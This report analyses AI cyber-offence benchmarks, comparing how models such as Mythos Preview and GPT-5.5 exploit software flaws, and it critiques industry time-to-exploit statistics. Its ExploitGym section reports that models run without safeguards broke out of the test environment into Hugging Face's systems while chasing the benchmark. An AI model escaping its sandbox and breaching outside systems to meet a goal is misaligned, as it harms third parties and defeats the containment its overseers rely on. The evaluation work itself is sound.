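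Successful attempts took an average of 55 minutes for Mythos Preview and 50 for GPT-5.5. The two-hour limit probably led the test to understate Mythos Preview's ability. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well past two hours, with no clear plateau. GPT-5.5 cost about $23 per successful attempt. Including failures, the whole test cost about $31,000, or about $260 per exploited flaw.

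### What share of the flaws is 157?

Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17%, but that rate treats every flaw in the collection as exploitable. Wang and colleagues didn't select for exploitability, and many of their flaws came from automated testing tools that report any crash. They estimate that 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable. If 65% are, that leaves about 584 flaws, and Mythos Preview's success rate rises to 27%, while GPT-5.5's rises from 13% to 21%. Mythos Preview's rate would be 29% if 60% of the flaws are exploitable and 25% if 70% are.

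The estimate is an expert guess, because nobody has worked out an exploit for each flaw. At least 239 of the flaws are exploitable, since at least one model exploited each of those across all the runs, including the six-hour ones. If there were no others, Mythos Preview's score would be 66%. That is surely too high, because the number was still rising with more time. The headline percentage therefore depends heavily on how many flaws are counted as exploitable, though the ranking of the models does not.

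In 69 of the 226 cases where Mythos Preview ran forbidden code and captured the secret string, it did so without using the flaw it had been given. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times. Usually the model found a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, it abandoned the intended flaw as useless and searched the program for another.

The lower count is more useful to a company that wants to know how dangerous a particular bug is. The higher count better reflects the threat from an attacker, who wouldn't care which flaw worked, and by that count the two leading models are almost level, at 226 and 210. But the programs are old versions, so a model may remember a flaw published since, although the judge rejects copies of public exploits. The 69 cases therefore include some independent discoveries and probably some remembered flaws. Dividing 226 by 584 doesn't make sense either,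 because a program whose intended flaw is useless may contain another that works.

These results all rely on a language model as judge. Lee and Brumley object to that and prefer checks that always give the same result. Their objection applies to only half of ExploitGym's grading, because the other half, which checks for a secret string, is as objective as anything in ExploitBench. Wang and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts on 58 attempts. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and a Claude judge agreed on 56. Both times Claude was wrong, it accepted an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. Claude was the only judge for the Mythos Preview runs, and if it made that mistake at the same rate there, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to matter.

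Models trying to capture the string by any available means have also caused harm outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models running on ExploitGym without their usual safeguards broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Decipher describes the break-in as an effort to solve the benchmark.

### The effect of mitigations

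Real systems have standard mitigations on, so the last column of the table is closer to what an attacker would face. When Wang and colleagues turned these on and re-ran every task that a model had solved, Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45, GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3. The other four models had no successes left.

The defences protected some kinds of software better than others. 25 of Mythos Preview's 107 exploits for user programs still worked, as did 17 of its 38 for V8 and 3 of its 12 for the kernel. Only 3 of GPT-5.5's 27 exploits for V8 still worked, but 8 of its 22 for the kernel did.

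These figures probably overstate the effect of the mitigations. The researchers re-ran only tasks that a model had already solved, and a second attempt can fail even if nothing has changed. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three attempts at the flaws it could exploit. If its ExploitGym results were about as repeatable, roughly 50 of its 157 exploits would have failed on a second attempt even without the mitigations, and the mitigations would account only for the fall from about 105 to 45. This rough calculation suggests that the mitigations stopped slightly more than half of the exploits that would otherwise have worked, rather than the 71% that the raw numbers imply. A second run with the mitigations off would show how many exploits fail by chance.

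There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because nobody retested Mythos Preview with mitigations on against the flaws it had missed the first time. It might have exploited a few of them.

Mythos Preview's success rate on V8 also differed between the two tests. With mitigations on, it exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. The choice of flaws explains much of the gap. According to Epoch AI, ExploitBench consists of flaws that are known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, while ExploitGym includes many that may not. ExploitBench also supplied the patch and allowed three attempts. Its figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve by picking the most promising flaws and trying several times, while ExploitGym's is closer to what a defender should expect for a typical V8 bug report.

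Safeguards worked well in the one setup that Wang and colleagues tested. With OpenAI's default filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it had taken any action. The scores above therefore describe what the models can do, but an ordinary customer would have got much less out of GPT-5.5.

### SCONE-bench and simulated theft

Anthropic's smart-contract test, SCONE-bench, measures exploits in dollars. The model receives a contract's code and has to steal the contract's money in a local simulation. SCONE-bench is the only one of these tests in which the model also has to find the flaw.

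The original version had 405 past cases. For an update in May 2026, Cheng and colleagues used 12 newer cases, all reported after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered them. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. The total for Anthropic's best models doubled every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since.

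Those doubling times are a poor measure of skill, because a contract that holds ten times as much money is not ten times as hard to exploit. With only 12 contracts, one large theft can also change the total a great deal. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from one contract that only it could exploit and another that only it and Opus 4.7 could. The more useful finding is the perfect success rate on cases the models had never seen, though it also means that this set can't measure further improvement.

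### Where attempts go wrong

An attempt can fail at many points, and Zhang and colleagues built POMA to find out where. Their November 2026 paper covers four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Most of the tasks were capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, self-contained security puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string. All four models used the same minimal harness, so that differences in their results would not come from the surrounding software.

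Models were better at planning exploits than at implementing them. Sonnet 5 produced an acceptable plan for 17 of 55 puzzles and an acceptable implementation for none. In a sample of 157 runs across models, 114 got no further than sending input to the target, with no evidence that the input had the intended effect. Only one run captured the string.

Revising the code rarely helped. Of 447 revisions, 7.6% made confirmed progress, 85% changed nothing and 7.2% undid something that had worked. In a smaller experiment, the models received a structured diagnosis of what had failed. They traced the error to its origin in eight of nine cases but wrote a precise fix in only three.

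This fits the idea that exploits are hard because each step depends on the ones before it. But it doesn't show that frontier models are bad at exploitation. On ten tasks that asked for a crash in real software, none of the runs fully matched the intended flaw, while other systems now pass 90% on CyberGym, a fairly similar test. POMA's matching rules are strict, its samples are small, and its minimal harness leaves out tools that help models keep track of their work. With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 real flaws in ExploitGym. The researchers also didn't test any Mythos model. Their results are better evidence of where models struggle without supporting tools than of how often they succeed with them.

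### Combining the tests

In Epoch AI's combined cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. That lead comes largely from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's simulated networks. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a plausible range of one to five months, which overlaps with Mythos Preview's.

The index also cleared up an argument over whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and the stronger one that Project Glasswing's partners received in April. Some published comparisons had used the early version, which was about level with GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

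Quirks in the individual tests carry over into an index of this kind. Most of the tests count a single attempt, but SCONE-bench allows eight and an OpenAI set of CTF tasks allows twelve. Epoch AI also gave Mythos Preview 100% on SCONE-bench because it exploited every contract in the set of 12, whereas most of the other models' scores appear to come from the original 405. Correcting this might reduce Mythos Preview's lead somewhat, though ExploitBench and ExploitGym show a large lead on their own. The wide range is a better summary than the seven-month figure.

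### Scores since May

Later models have continued to improve, though more gradually. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* reproduces a table that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 73.5% on ExploitBench, nearly matching Mythos Preview at 74.2%, and Mythos 5 scores 78%. These scores can't be compared with the leaderboard from May, where Mythos Preview scored 9.90 out of 16, or 62%. The same model scores twelve points higher in OpenAI's table, so the test must have been run or scored differently.

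Lee and Brumley argued in May that Mythos Preview's scores were an early indication of what public models would do. Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to become widely available within six to twelve months. Judging by this one test, that happened sooner, since GPT-5.6 was broadly available within months. However, safeguards may prevent its users from using the ability that the score measures.

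In July, Anthropic added ExploitGym to the tests it reports for new models, and CAISI also uses ExploitBench. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### A flaw to start from

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test models on flaws that somebody else has already found. ExploitBench also supplies the patch, so its results apply reasonably well to an attacker who studies a newly published fix but poorly to one facing unfamiliar code. ExploitGym withholds the patch but supplies an input that triggers the flaw. It also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android, and counts only code execution, although an attacker can do damage by reading private data without running code.

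Multiplying these success rates by a model's rate of finding flaws would probably underestimate how often the strongest models can both find and exploit one, because they can choose which of the flaws they find to exploit. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview kept choosing the same two bugs because they were the easiest to exploit, and in ExploitGym it often abandoned the flaw it had been given for a better one nearby.

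## What does time-to-exploit measure, and why do published figures disagree?

Time-to-exploit is the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability, or the release of its patch, and the first known attack that uses it. If a company discloses a flaw on 10 March and attackers first use it on 20 March, the time-to-exploit is ten days. If they first used it on 5 March, it is minus five days. Security companies average these figures over many flaws and publish the result as a guide to how quickly defenders need to patch.

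The averages differ widely. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives an estimated mean of −7 days (Kutscher, 2026). Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* gives a mean of 44 days. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, gives a median of 120 days (Garrity, 2026). Zero Day Clock, a public website that charts the measure, gives a median of zero and a mean of 21 days in its *Methodology*.

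The figures from Mandiant, Flashpoint, VulnCheck and Zero Day Clock differ mainly because each publisher made different choices about which flaws to include, which dates to use and how to average the results. All four benefit if patching looks urgent, which is a reason for caution about their conclusions but doesn't explain why their figures differ. The first three sell security services, and Zero Day Clock, according to Resilient Cyber, is the work of Sergej Epp, an executive at the security company Sysdig.

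### A worked example

Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws 10 days before disclosure, on the day of disclosure, and 2, 30 and 200 days after it, respectively. The table shows how the average changes under different rules.

| Rule | Mean (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Include all five, with the zero-day at −10 | 44.4 | 2 |
| Count the zero-day as 0 | 46.4 | 2 |
| Leave out the zero-day | 58 | 16 |
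| Leave out everything exploited on day 0 or earlier | 77.3 | 30 |
| Start the clock 15 days later | 29.4 | −13 |
| Stop observing at day 60 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Stop observing at day 1 | −5 | −5 |

The mean of 44.4 days isn't close to the time for any of the five flaws, and the slowest one accounts for most of it. The median is closer to the time a defender has with a typical flaw on this list, but it doesn't show that one flaw went unexploited for more than six months.

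Whether to include zero-days depends on what the figure is for. A company deciding how fast to patch should look mainly at the other four flaws, because nobody could have installed a patch in time to stop the attack on day −10. Someone who wants to know how often attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is available needs the zero-day in the data.

The last two rows matter most for reading trends, because researchers have always had less time to observe recent flaws than old ones. Attackers behave identically in every row, but if researchers stop observing at day 60, they miss the slowest case and the mean falls from 44.4 days to 5.5.

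### When the clock starts

The clock can start when the vendor releases a patch, when someone first describes the flaw in public, when the CVE appears, or when the flaw enters the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database built on the CVE catalogue. These dates can be far apart. In an extreme example from *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026), a flaw in the mail program Sendmail became public in 1983, but its CVE number begins with 1999 and its entry doesn't mention the earlier date.

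Smaller gaps are common and can change the result just as much. Tenable, another security vendor, found that flaws take an average of 15 days to reach the NVD, and Zero Day Clock starts counting only then. A flaw that attackers first use ten days after disclosure could therefore be recorded as a zero-day, exploited five days before disclosure, even though anyone who read the software vendor's announcement had ten days' warning. In the worked example, a 15-day delay raises the number of flaws with a negative time from one to three.

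VulnCheck counts from the date a CVE is published, which it uses to approximate when defenders learn about the flaw. Its researcher Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). Garrity also cautions in *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) that a flaw exploited on the day its CVE appears is not always a zero-day.

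Mandiant measures time-to-exploit from the patch's release. This works well for N-days, because the patch gives defenders a remedy and shows attackers where to look. For zero-days, oddly, a slower vendor produces a lower number. If attackers start using two flaws on the same day, and the vendors release patches 5 and 30 days later, the times are −5 and −30 days.

This affected Mandiant's study of 246 flaws disclosed in 2021 and 2022. Seven of them had no patch, so the researchers stopped counting days for those at the end of the year. According to Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32 if they had kept counting. A fall in Mandiant's average can therefore come from faster attackers, a larger share of zero-days or slower vendors, and readers can't tell which from the average alone.

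### What counts as exploitation

Flashpoint's figures for 2020 show how much the end point matters. *Why Vulnerability Management Teams Need to Patch Faster* (Flashpoint, 2022) reported an average of 6.5 days from the disclosure of a flaw to the publication of exploit code, or 3.6 days if measured from the patch. Flashpoint now gives 745 days for the same year because its newer series ends at the first observed attack. Jericho, who works on Flashpoint's vulnerability database, explains that the company originally used "time to exploit" to mean the time until somebody published an exploit.

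The appearance of public exploit code is a poor proxy for an attack. Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72% of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public proof of concept or exploit, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The proxy is also getting worse, because more of the public code is now AI-generated and some of that code doesn't work. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, up 16.5% from a year earlier on its measure of same-year coverage, and attributed much of the growth to AI-generated code. A data series that measures time to the first public code could therefore show AI speeding up exploitation even if the code were useless to an attacker.

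Still, exploit code and attacks are related. *Think Fast*, an earlier Mandiant study (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), lists nine flaws for which possible attacks began within two days of the code's publication. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that attacks began an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. Publishing the code may not have caused the earlier attacks, because people tend to write exploits for the flaws most worth attacking.

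A third possible end point is the day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its KEV listing, and reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year while the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. But CISA publishes the date it listed a flaw, not the date of the first attack, so these numbers would fall if CISA listed flaws faster, even if attackers hadn't changed.

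The true date of the first attack is also unknown. Metrick and colleagues note that victims often don't disclose when an attack began, and that some attacks probably happened before anyone noticed them. Better detection therefore tends to shorten the measured time-to-exploit by revealing earlier attacks. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* suggests this may explain part of the drop in 2023.

### The published series

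The table lists the main series and their definitions. All are vendor figures except Zero Day Clock's, which come from public data, including VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws.

| Publisher | From | To | Statistic | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Mean, days | 63 (2018–19), 44 (2020–early 2021), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimated) |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed attack | Mean, days | 745 (2020), 518 (2021), 405 (2022), 296 (2023), 115 (2024), 44 (2025) |
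| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of attack | Share on or before publication | 23.6% (2024), 29.0% (2025), 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of attack | Median, days | 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | NVD publication | Earliest date in its exploitation sources | Median, days | 771 (2018), 485 (2019), 231 (2020), 68 (2021), 68 (2022), 5.3 (2023), 0.5 (2024), 0 (2025) |

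Information Security Buzz gives Mandiant's figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the two later ones.

The first two rows both list 44 days, and secondary accounts credit that figure to both companies. Mandiant's 44 days is for 2020 and early 2021. Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* (2026) confirms that the 44 days for 2025 is Flashpoint's. The match is a coincidence, since the two companies measure from different dates and include different flaws. Mandiant's own figure for 2025 differs from Flashpoint's by 51 days.

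The two companies also study different mixes of flaws. Of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 study, 97 (70%) were zero-days. Flashpoint reports that N-days make up over 80% of the exploited flaws it has tracked in the past four years. A list that is mostly zero-days will have a much lower average time-to-exploit than one that is mostly N-days.

Changes in the share of zero-days also affect Mandiant's trend. Zero-days made up 61% or 62% of its cases in the two studies before 2023, so the jump to 70% would have lowered the mean even if attackers had taken just as long to exploit each kind of flaw. The N-day figures are more useful for deciding how fast to patch, and they don't show a steady fall. Duo quotes Mandiant's researchers as saying that N-day exploitation may have slowed slightly in 2021 and 2022, while a high proportion of zero-days pulled the overall average down.

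N-day exploitation seems to have sped up in 2023, though the sample is small, at 41 flaws. Attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of disclosure, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. Only two (5%) took longer than six months, compared with about a quarter in earlier years. Mandiant published these results in October 2024, more than nine months after the last of the flaws became public, so a short observation period can't explain the whole change.

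### One set of flaws, two percentages

VulnCheck reports that attackers exploited 29% of the 2025 flaws on its list on or before the day of publication. Zero Day Clock reports 54% for the same year. It relies heavily on VulnCheck's list, so the two figures probably cover mostly the same flaws.

VulnCheck's 29% comes to 256 of the 884 flaws, of any age, for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Only 47.7% of the 884, or about 422, had CVE numbers from 2025. Zero Day Clock groups flaws by the year in the CVE number, and its 54% is about 261 of the 483 it lists for 2025. Both publishers therefore count around 260 very fast cases, but VulnCheck's percentage is lower because it divides by a larger total that includes older flaws.

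The same choice explains most of the gap between a median of 120 days and a median of zero. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the full distribution, including the many old flaws that a single average does not show.

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day, or before publication | 254 (29%) | 114 (23%) |
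| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| Over 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| CVE not yet published | 2 | 2 |

VulnCheck's median time-to-exploit fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than two years old. The share exploited before publication or within 31 days after it barely changed, from 38% to 39%. The data therefore give little support to Garrity's conclusion that attackers appear to be exploiting flaws faster.

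One possible reason is that detection changed. VulnCheck added a large new source of attack reports in 2025 and began logging attacks on its own decoy machines that October. New sensors tend to pick up old flaws that attackers have been using unnoticed for years, and each one adds a very long time-to-exploit to the data. If that backlog has since shrunk, the median would fall without any change in how quickly attackers work.

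### Why recent years look faster

Suppose attackers' behaviour never changed, and their first attacks on flaws were spread evenly over the six years after disclosure. At the end of 2025, a researcher looking at flaws disclosed at the start of 2020 would see all six years of attacks and calculate a mean time-to-exploit of three years. For flaws disclosed at the start of 2025, the researcher would see only the first year of attacks, and the mean would be six months. The mean would appear to have fallen by 83% even though attackers were behaving the same way.

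Statisticians call this problem censoring. It clearly affects Zero Day Clock, which groups flaws by the year in their CVE number. Its median time-to-exploit for 2018 is 771 days. A flaw disclosed on the first day of 2025 had been public for only 495 days when Zero Day Clock audited its figures in May 2026, so no flaw disclosed in 2025 could yet have taken as long as the 2018 median. Flashpoint doesn't state whether it groups flaws by year of disclosure or year of first attack. If it groups them by disclosure, much of the fall in its figure from 745 days to 44 could come from the same effect.

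The early years have a different problem. CISA's list began only in November 2021, and Zero Day Clock uses the listing date as the exploitation date. A flaw published in July 2018 and added when the list began would have a recorded time-to-exploit of about 1,200 days, even if attackers had used it within a week. For flaws published before 2022 that have no suitable attack date, Zero Day Clock tries to correct this by using dates from a database of exploit code. This helps, but the early part of the series, unlike the later part, then partly measures when exploit code was published.

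Jericho makes a similar criticism of the early data and thinks the chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else". He also points out that the site gave two definitions of its measure, one ending with confirmed exploitation and the other with the availability of an exploit. Jericho's employer sells a rival database, but his objections are easy to check and mostly valid. Zero Day Clock also had 320 zero-days for 2024, while Flashpoint's database had 89.

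Zero Day Clock has changed its method over time. According to its earlier description, the site counted the creation of a public proof of concept as an exploit and set negative values to zero when calculating the median. It now includes only flaws with confirmed attacks. Its median for 2021 is now 68 days, while Resilient Cyber reported 84 days from an earlier version. Such revisions are normal for a new dataset, but they are another reason not to put much weight on the exact figures.

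By August 2026, Zero Day Clock's mean for the year had turned negative. Incomplete data can make the mean negative, as the last row of the worked example shows. When observation stops at day 1, only the flaws exploited on days −10 and 0 have entered the data, so the mean is −5. The zero-day is real, but the mean is negative only because the slower cases are missing. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, a post for the security vendor StackHawk, acknowledges that 2026 was incomplete but wrongly argues that this can only pull the average towards zero, not make it negative. Gerlach also relies on the site trimming the most extreme values from each end before averaging, but trimming can't correct for attacks that haven't happened yet.

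Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis* recommends a better method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. This standard technique from medical trials would include flaws not yet exploited for as long as researchers have observed them. It would not produce a median time-to-exploit for all published flaws, because attackers are known to exploit only 1% or 2% of them. It would instead show the share exploited by each date, which is more useful than a median.

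A simpler method gives every flaw the same window. Garrity grouped CVEs by the half-year in which they appeared and counted how many were exploited within 31 days. The count was roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, though the latest figure may rise a little as late evidence comes in. The number of new CVEs grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, so the chance of any particular flaw being exploited quickly fell, which an average over only exploited flaws can't show.

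### How long organisations take to patch

Time-to-exploit matters because organisations patch slowly. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports that most enterprises need roughly five months to halve their open exposure. If exposure keeps halving at that rate, about 98% of vulnerable machines are still unpatched after five days, 82% after 44 days and 3% after 745 days.

This suggests that a real fall from 745 days to 44 would hurt defenders badly, while a further fall to five days would change much less, because most machines are still unpatched after 44 days. The calculation is rough because the five-month figure covers all open flaws, and a sensible security team patches the dangerous ones first. For a team that already patches urgent flaws within a week or two, the difference between 44 days and five matters a great deal.

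Other patching figures look much better. Gerlach gives a median of about 20 days to test and deploy a fix. Estimates can differ this much because they include different flaws, and because a median over completed repairs leaves out machines that nobody ever patches. Empirical Security warns that average repair times can improve without any meaningful reduction in exposure.

VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports an analysis of 52 exploited flaws by the security company Qualys. For 88% of them, organisations patched more slowly than attackers exploited the flaw. For about half of the 52, an exploit existed before the patch, so no organisation could have patched in time. For around 20 of the other 26, the patch came first but organisations still applied it too late. The analysis covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so the result doesn't apply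 to the typical CVE.

Verizon's 2026 annual breach report points in the same direction, according to Tenable (2026), which contributed data to it. Tenable describes a significant increase in the number of flaws on CISA's must-patch list and a growing delay between disclosure and repair. Both findings concern defenders' workload and speed, so they don't establish that attackers have become faster. Garrity reports that CISA's guidance now calls for patching some of the riskiest flaws within three days.

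Attacks on a flaw also usually continue after the first one. Government agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) found that attackers have most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*). A company that patches a month after the first attack can therefore still avoid most of the later ones, though a headline about negative time-to-exploit might lead it to overlook this.

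### Does AI explain the trend?

Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* attributes the fall in exploit time on Zero Day Clock's chart to AI. Gerlach also credits AI, citing cases in which models found flaws or wrote exploits cheaply. Sivesind (2026), in *Why Time Is Your Biggest Vulnerability in the AI Era*, repeats the security company Synack's claim that AI has reduced the window from days or weeks to hours. Synack's evidence is more than 11,000 vulnerabilities it found in its own work. These can show what kinds of flaws exist, but not when criminals first attacked them.

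Most of the fall in time-to-exploit came too early for AI models to have caused it. Zero Day Clock's median had already fallen from 771 days to 5.3 for flaws from 2023. Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023. Models before Claude Opus 4.6 may well have helped attackers write simple exploits, but even that model, in early 2026, failed in almost all of its attempts to exploit the Firefox flaws it had found.

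Rapid7 found that the median time to exploitation was already one day in 2022, and that attackers exploited 56% of the flaws it studied within a week, TechTarget reported. The Five Eyes agencies, which don't sell security products, found that most of the top exploited flaws of 2023 began as zero-days, up from less than half in 2022. More zero-day attacks, better detection and changes in record-keeping can explain much of the trend without AI.

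Mandiant doesn't attribute its 2025 figure to AI either. Kutscher writes that attackers used AI to speed up parts of their work, but that the company doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Mandiant's business is investigating breaches and it could easily have promoted the opposite view, so this is fairly strong evidence for the period up to the end of 2025.

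The evidence for or against an effect from AI is much weaker for 2026. VulnCheck's flat count of early exploitation suggests that AI had not produced a large increase in fast attacks by June. But few attackers could have used a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview in those months, because Anthropic had restricted access to it since April. Reports of attacks also arrive late. The first half of 2026 is therefore a poor test of what happens once such models are widely available.

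If AI starts to drive the trend in time-to-exploit, the effect should appear first in flaws that are hard to exploit. Help Net Security describes two flaws from Mandiant's 2023 study. Attackers exploited a simple one in a WordPress payment add-on soon after an exploit became available. A memory error in Fortinet's network equipment took much longer, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because attackers had to get past several mitigations. A model that can do such difficult work should shorten the delay for hard flaws much more than for simple ones. VulnCheck breaks its timings down by product type, but none of the published series separates easy flaws from hard ones.

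## How fast do models build exploits from published patches?

In a laboratory test, researchers give a model a patch and time how long it takes to build a working exploit. They know when the work began and can count the patches that never led to an exploit. Records of real attacks can't show how long an exploit takes to build, because nobody knows when the attackers started or how many gave up. The test is a controlled form of time-to-exploit, but it times only the building of the exploit, not the rest of an attack.

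*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the main test of this kind, which Anthropic published in June. The researchers gave Anthropic's models 39 published patches, 18 for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from each set, the fastest in under an hour.

### Why a patch helps an attacker

*Patch2Vuln* (2026), a study of Linux updates, points out that a patch shows an attacker both where a flaw was and what change removed it. Comparing the two versions can therefore reveal what the old one did wrong. An attacker can read the changed lines if the software is open source, but otherwise has to compare two compiled programs, which no longer contain the programmers' comments or variable names, and few people have the skills to do that.

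*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a patch helps a model build an exploit. GPT-5.6 tried to exploit known flaws in 20 compiled programs, once with the patched version and once without. It exploited two of the flaws without the patch and five with it. A difference of three tasks is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the run records show how the patches helped. Some led the model directly to an exploitable flaw, while others helped it abandon an unpromising flaw and look for another that the new version had fixed.

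Fixes for open-source software are often public well before the official disclosure. *PoCEvolve* (2026) covers 26,803 CVEs with fixes on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, the fix came before the CVE entry, by a median of 18 days. Any industry series that counts from the CVE entry misses that period. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public patch. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that some attackers could get a head start that would be missed by counting from either the CVE entry or the patch.

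### The Firefox patches

The 18 Firefox patches fixed flaws in SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine. Mozilla shipped 15 of them in Firefox 148 in February 2026 and three in Firefox 149 in March. For each patch, the model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and two builds of the engine, one from before the fix and one from after. The researchers withheld Mozilla's test for the fix and its private bug report. The model had no internet access.

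In the first stage, the models only had to trigger each flaw with a proof of concept (PoC) that crashed the old build but not the new one. Six models each made three attempts at each flaw, with up to three million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 triggered 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Mythos Preview triggered 14. Mythos Preview's first PoC took about 12 minutes, and 13 of its 14 took no more than 40 minutes, about half the time Opus 4.8 needed for its 11. Mythos Preview's last PoC took roughly three hours.

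Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts at each flaw, it triggered seven of the flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so with only one. Consistency saves an attacker time because fewer attempts fail.

In the second stage, the models started from their PoCs and had three attempts to turn each one into an exploit. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret from a file that the engine's rules made inaccessible, and it had to fail on the patched build. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none. Opus 4.8 triggered nearly 80% as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited only a quarter as many.

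### The Windows patches

The second set tested the models on compiled programs, because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows. It consisted of 21 kernel flaws that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each flaw allowed privilege escalation, meaning it could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine.

The model received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the old and new files, Microsoft's public debugging information and its short advisory. The researchers added a partial reconstruction of the code and a list of the functions that had changed. The model then worked on a live Windows machine from an account with few privileges. Afterwards the researchers re-ran each exploit on a fresh machine, and a language model checked that each one used the assigned flaw and involved no cheating.

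Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash came after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. Opus 4.8 crashed it with 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each, so the models were again fairly close at this stage.

Only Mythos Preview achieved privilege escalation, which it did with eight flaws for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 located the kernel's code and could read and write kernel memory, but it never combined these steps into a complete exploit.

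Some press coverage missed the difference between the two stages. The model produced crashes for 18 of the Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes, but The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports these as exploits.

### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

In its advisories, Microsoft forecasts how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and many organisations use such ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and escalated privileges with at least one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

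The 13 crashes are weak evidence about the ratings, and the eight exploits are better. Mythos Preview triggered 18 flaws in all, these 13 and five of the seven that Microsoft had rated higher. If it also triggered every flaw it exploited, at most five of the exploits used higher-rated flaws and at least three used lower-rated ones.

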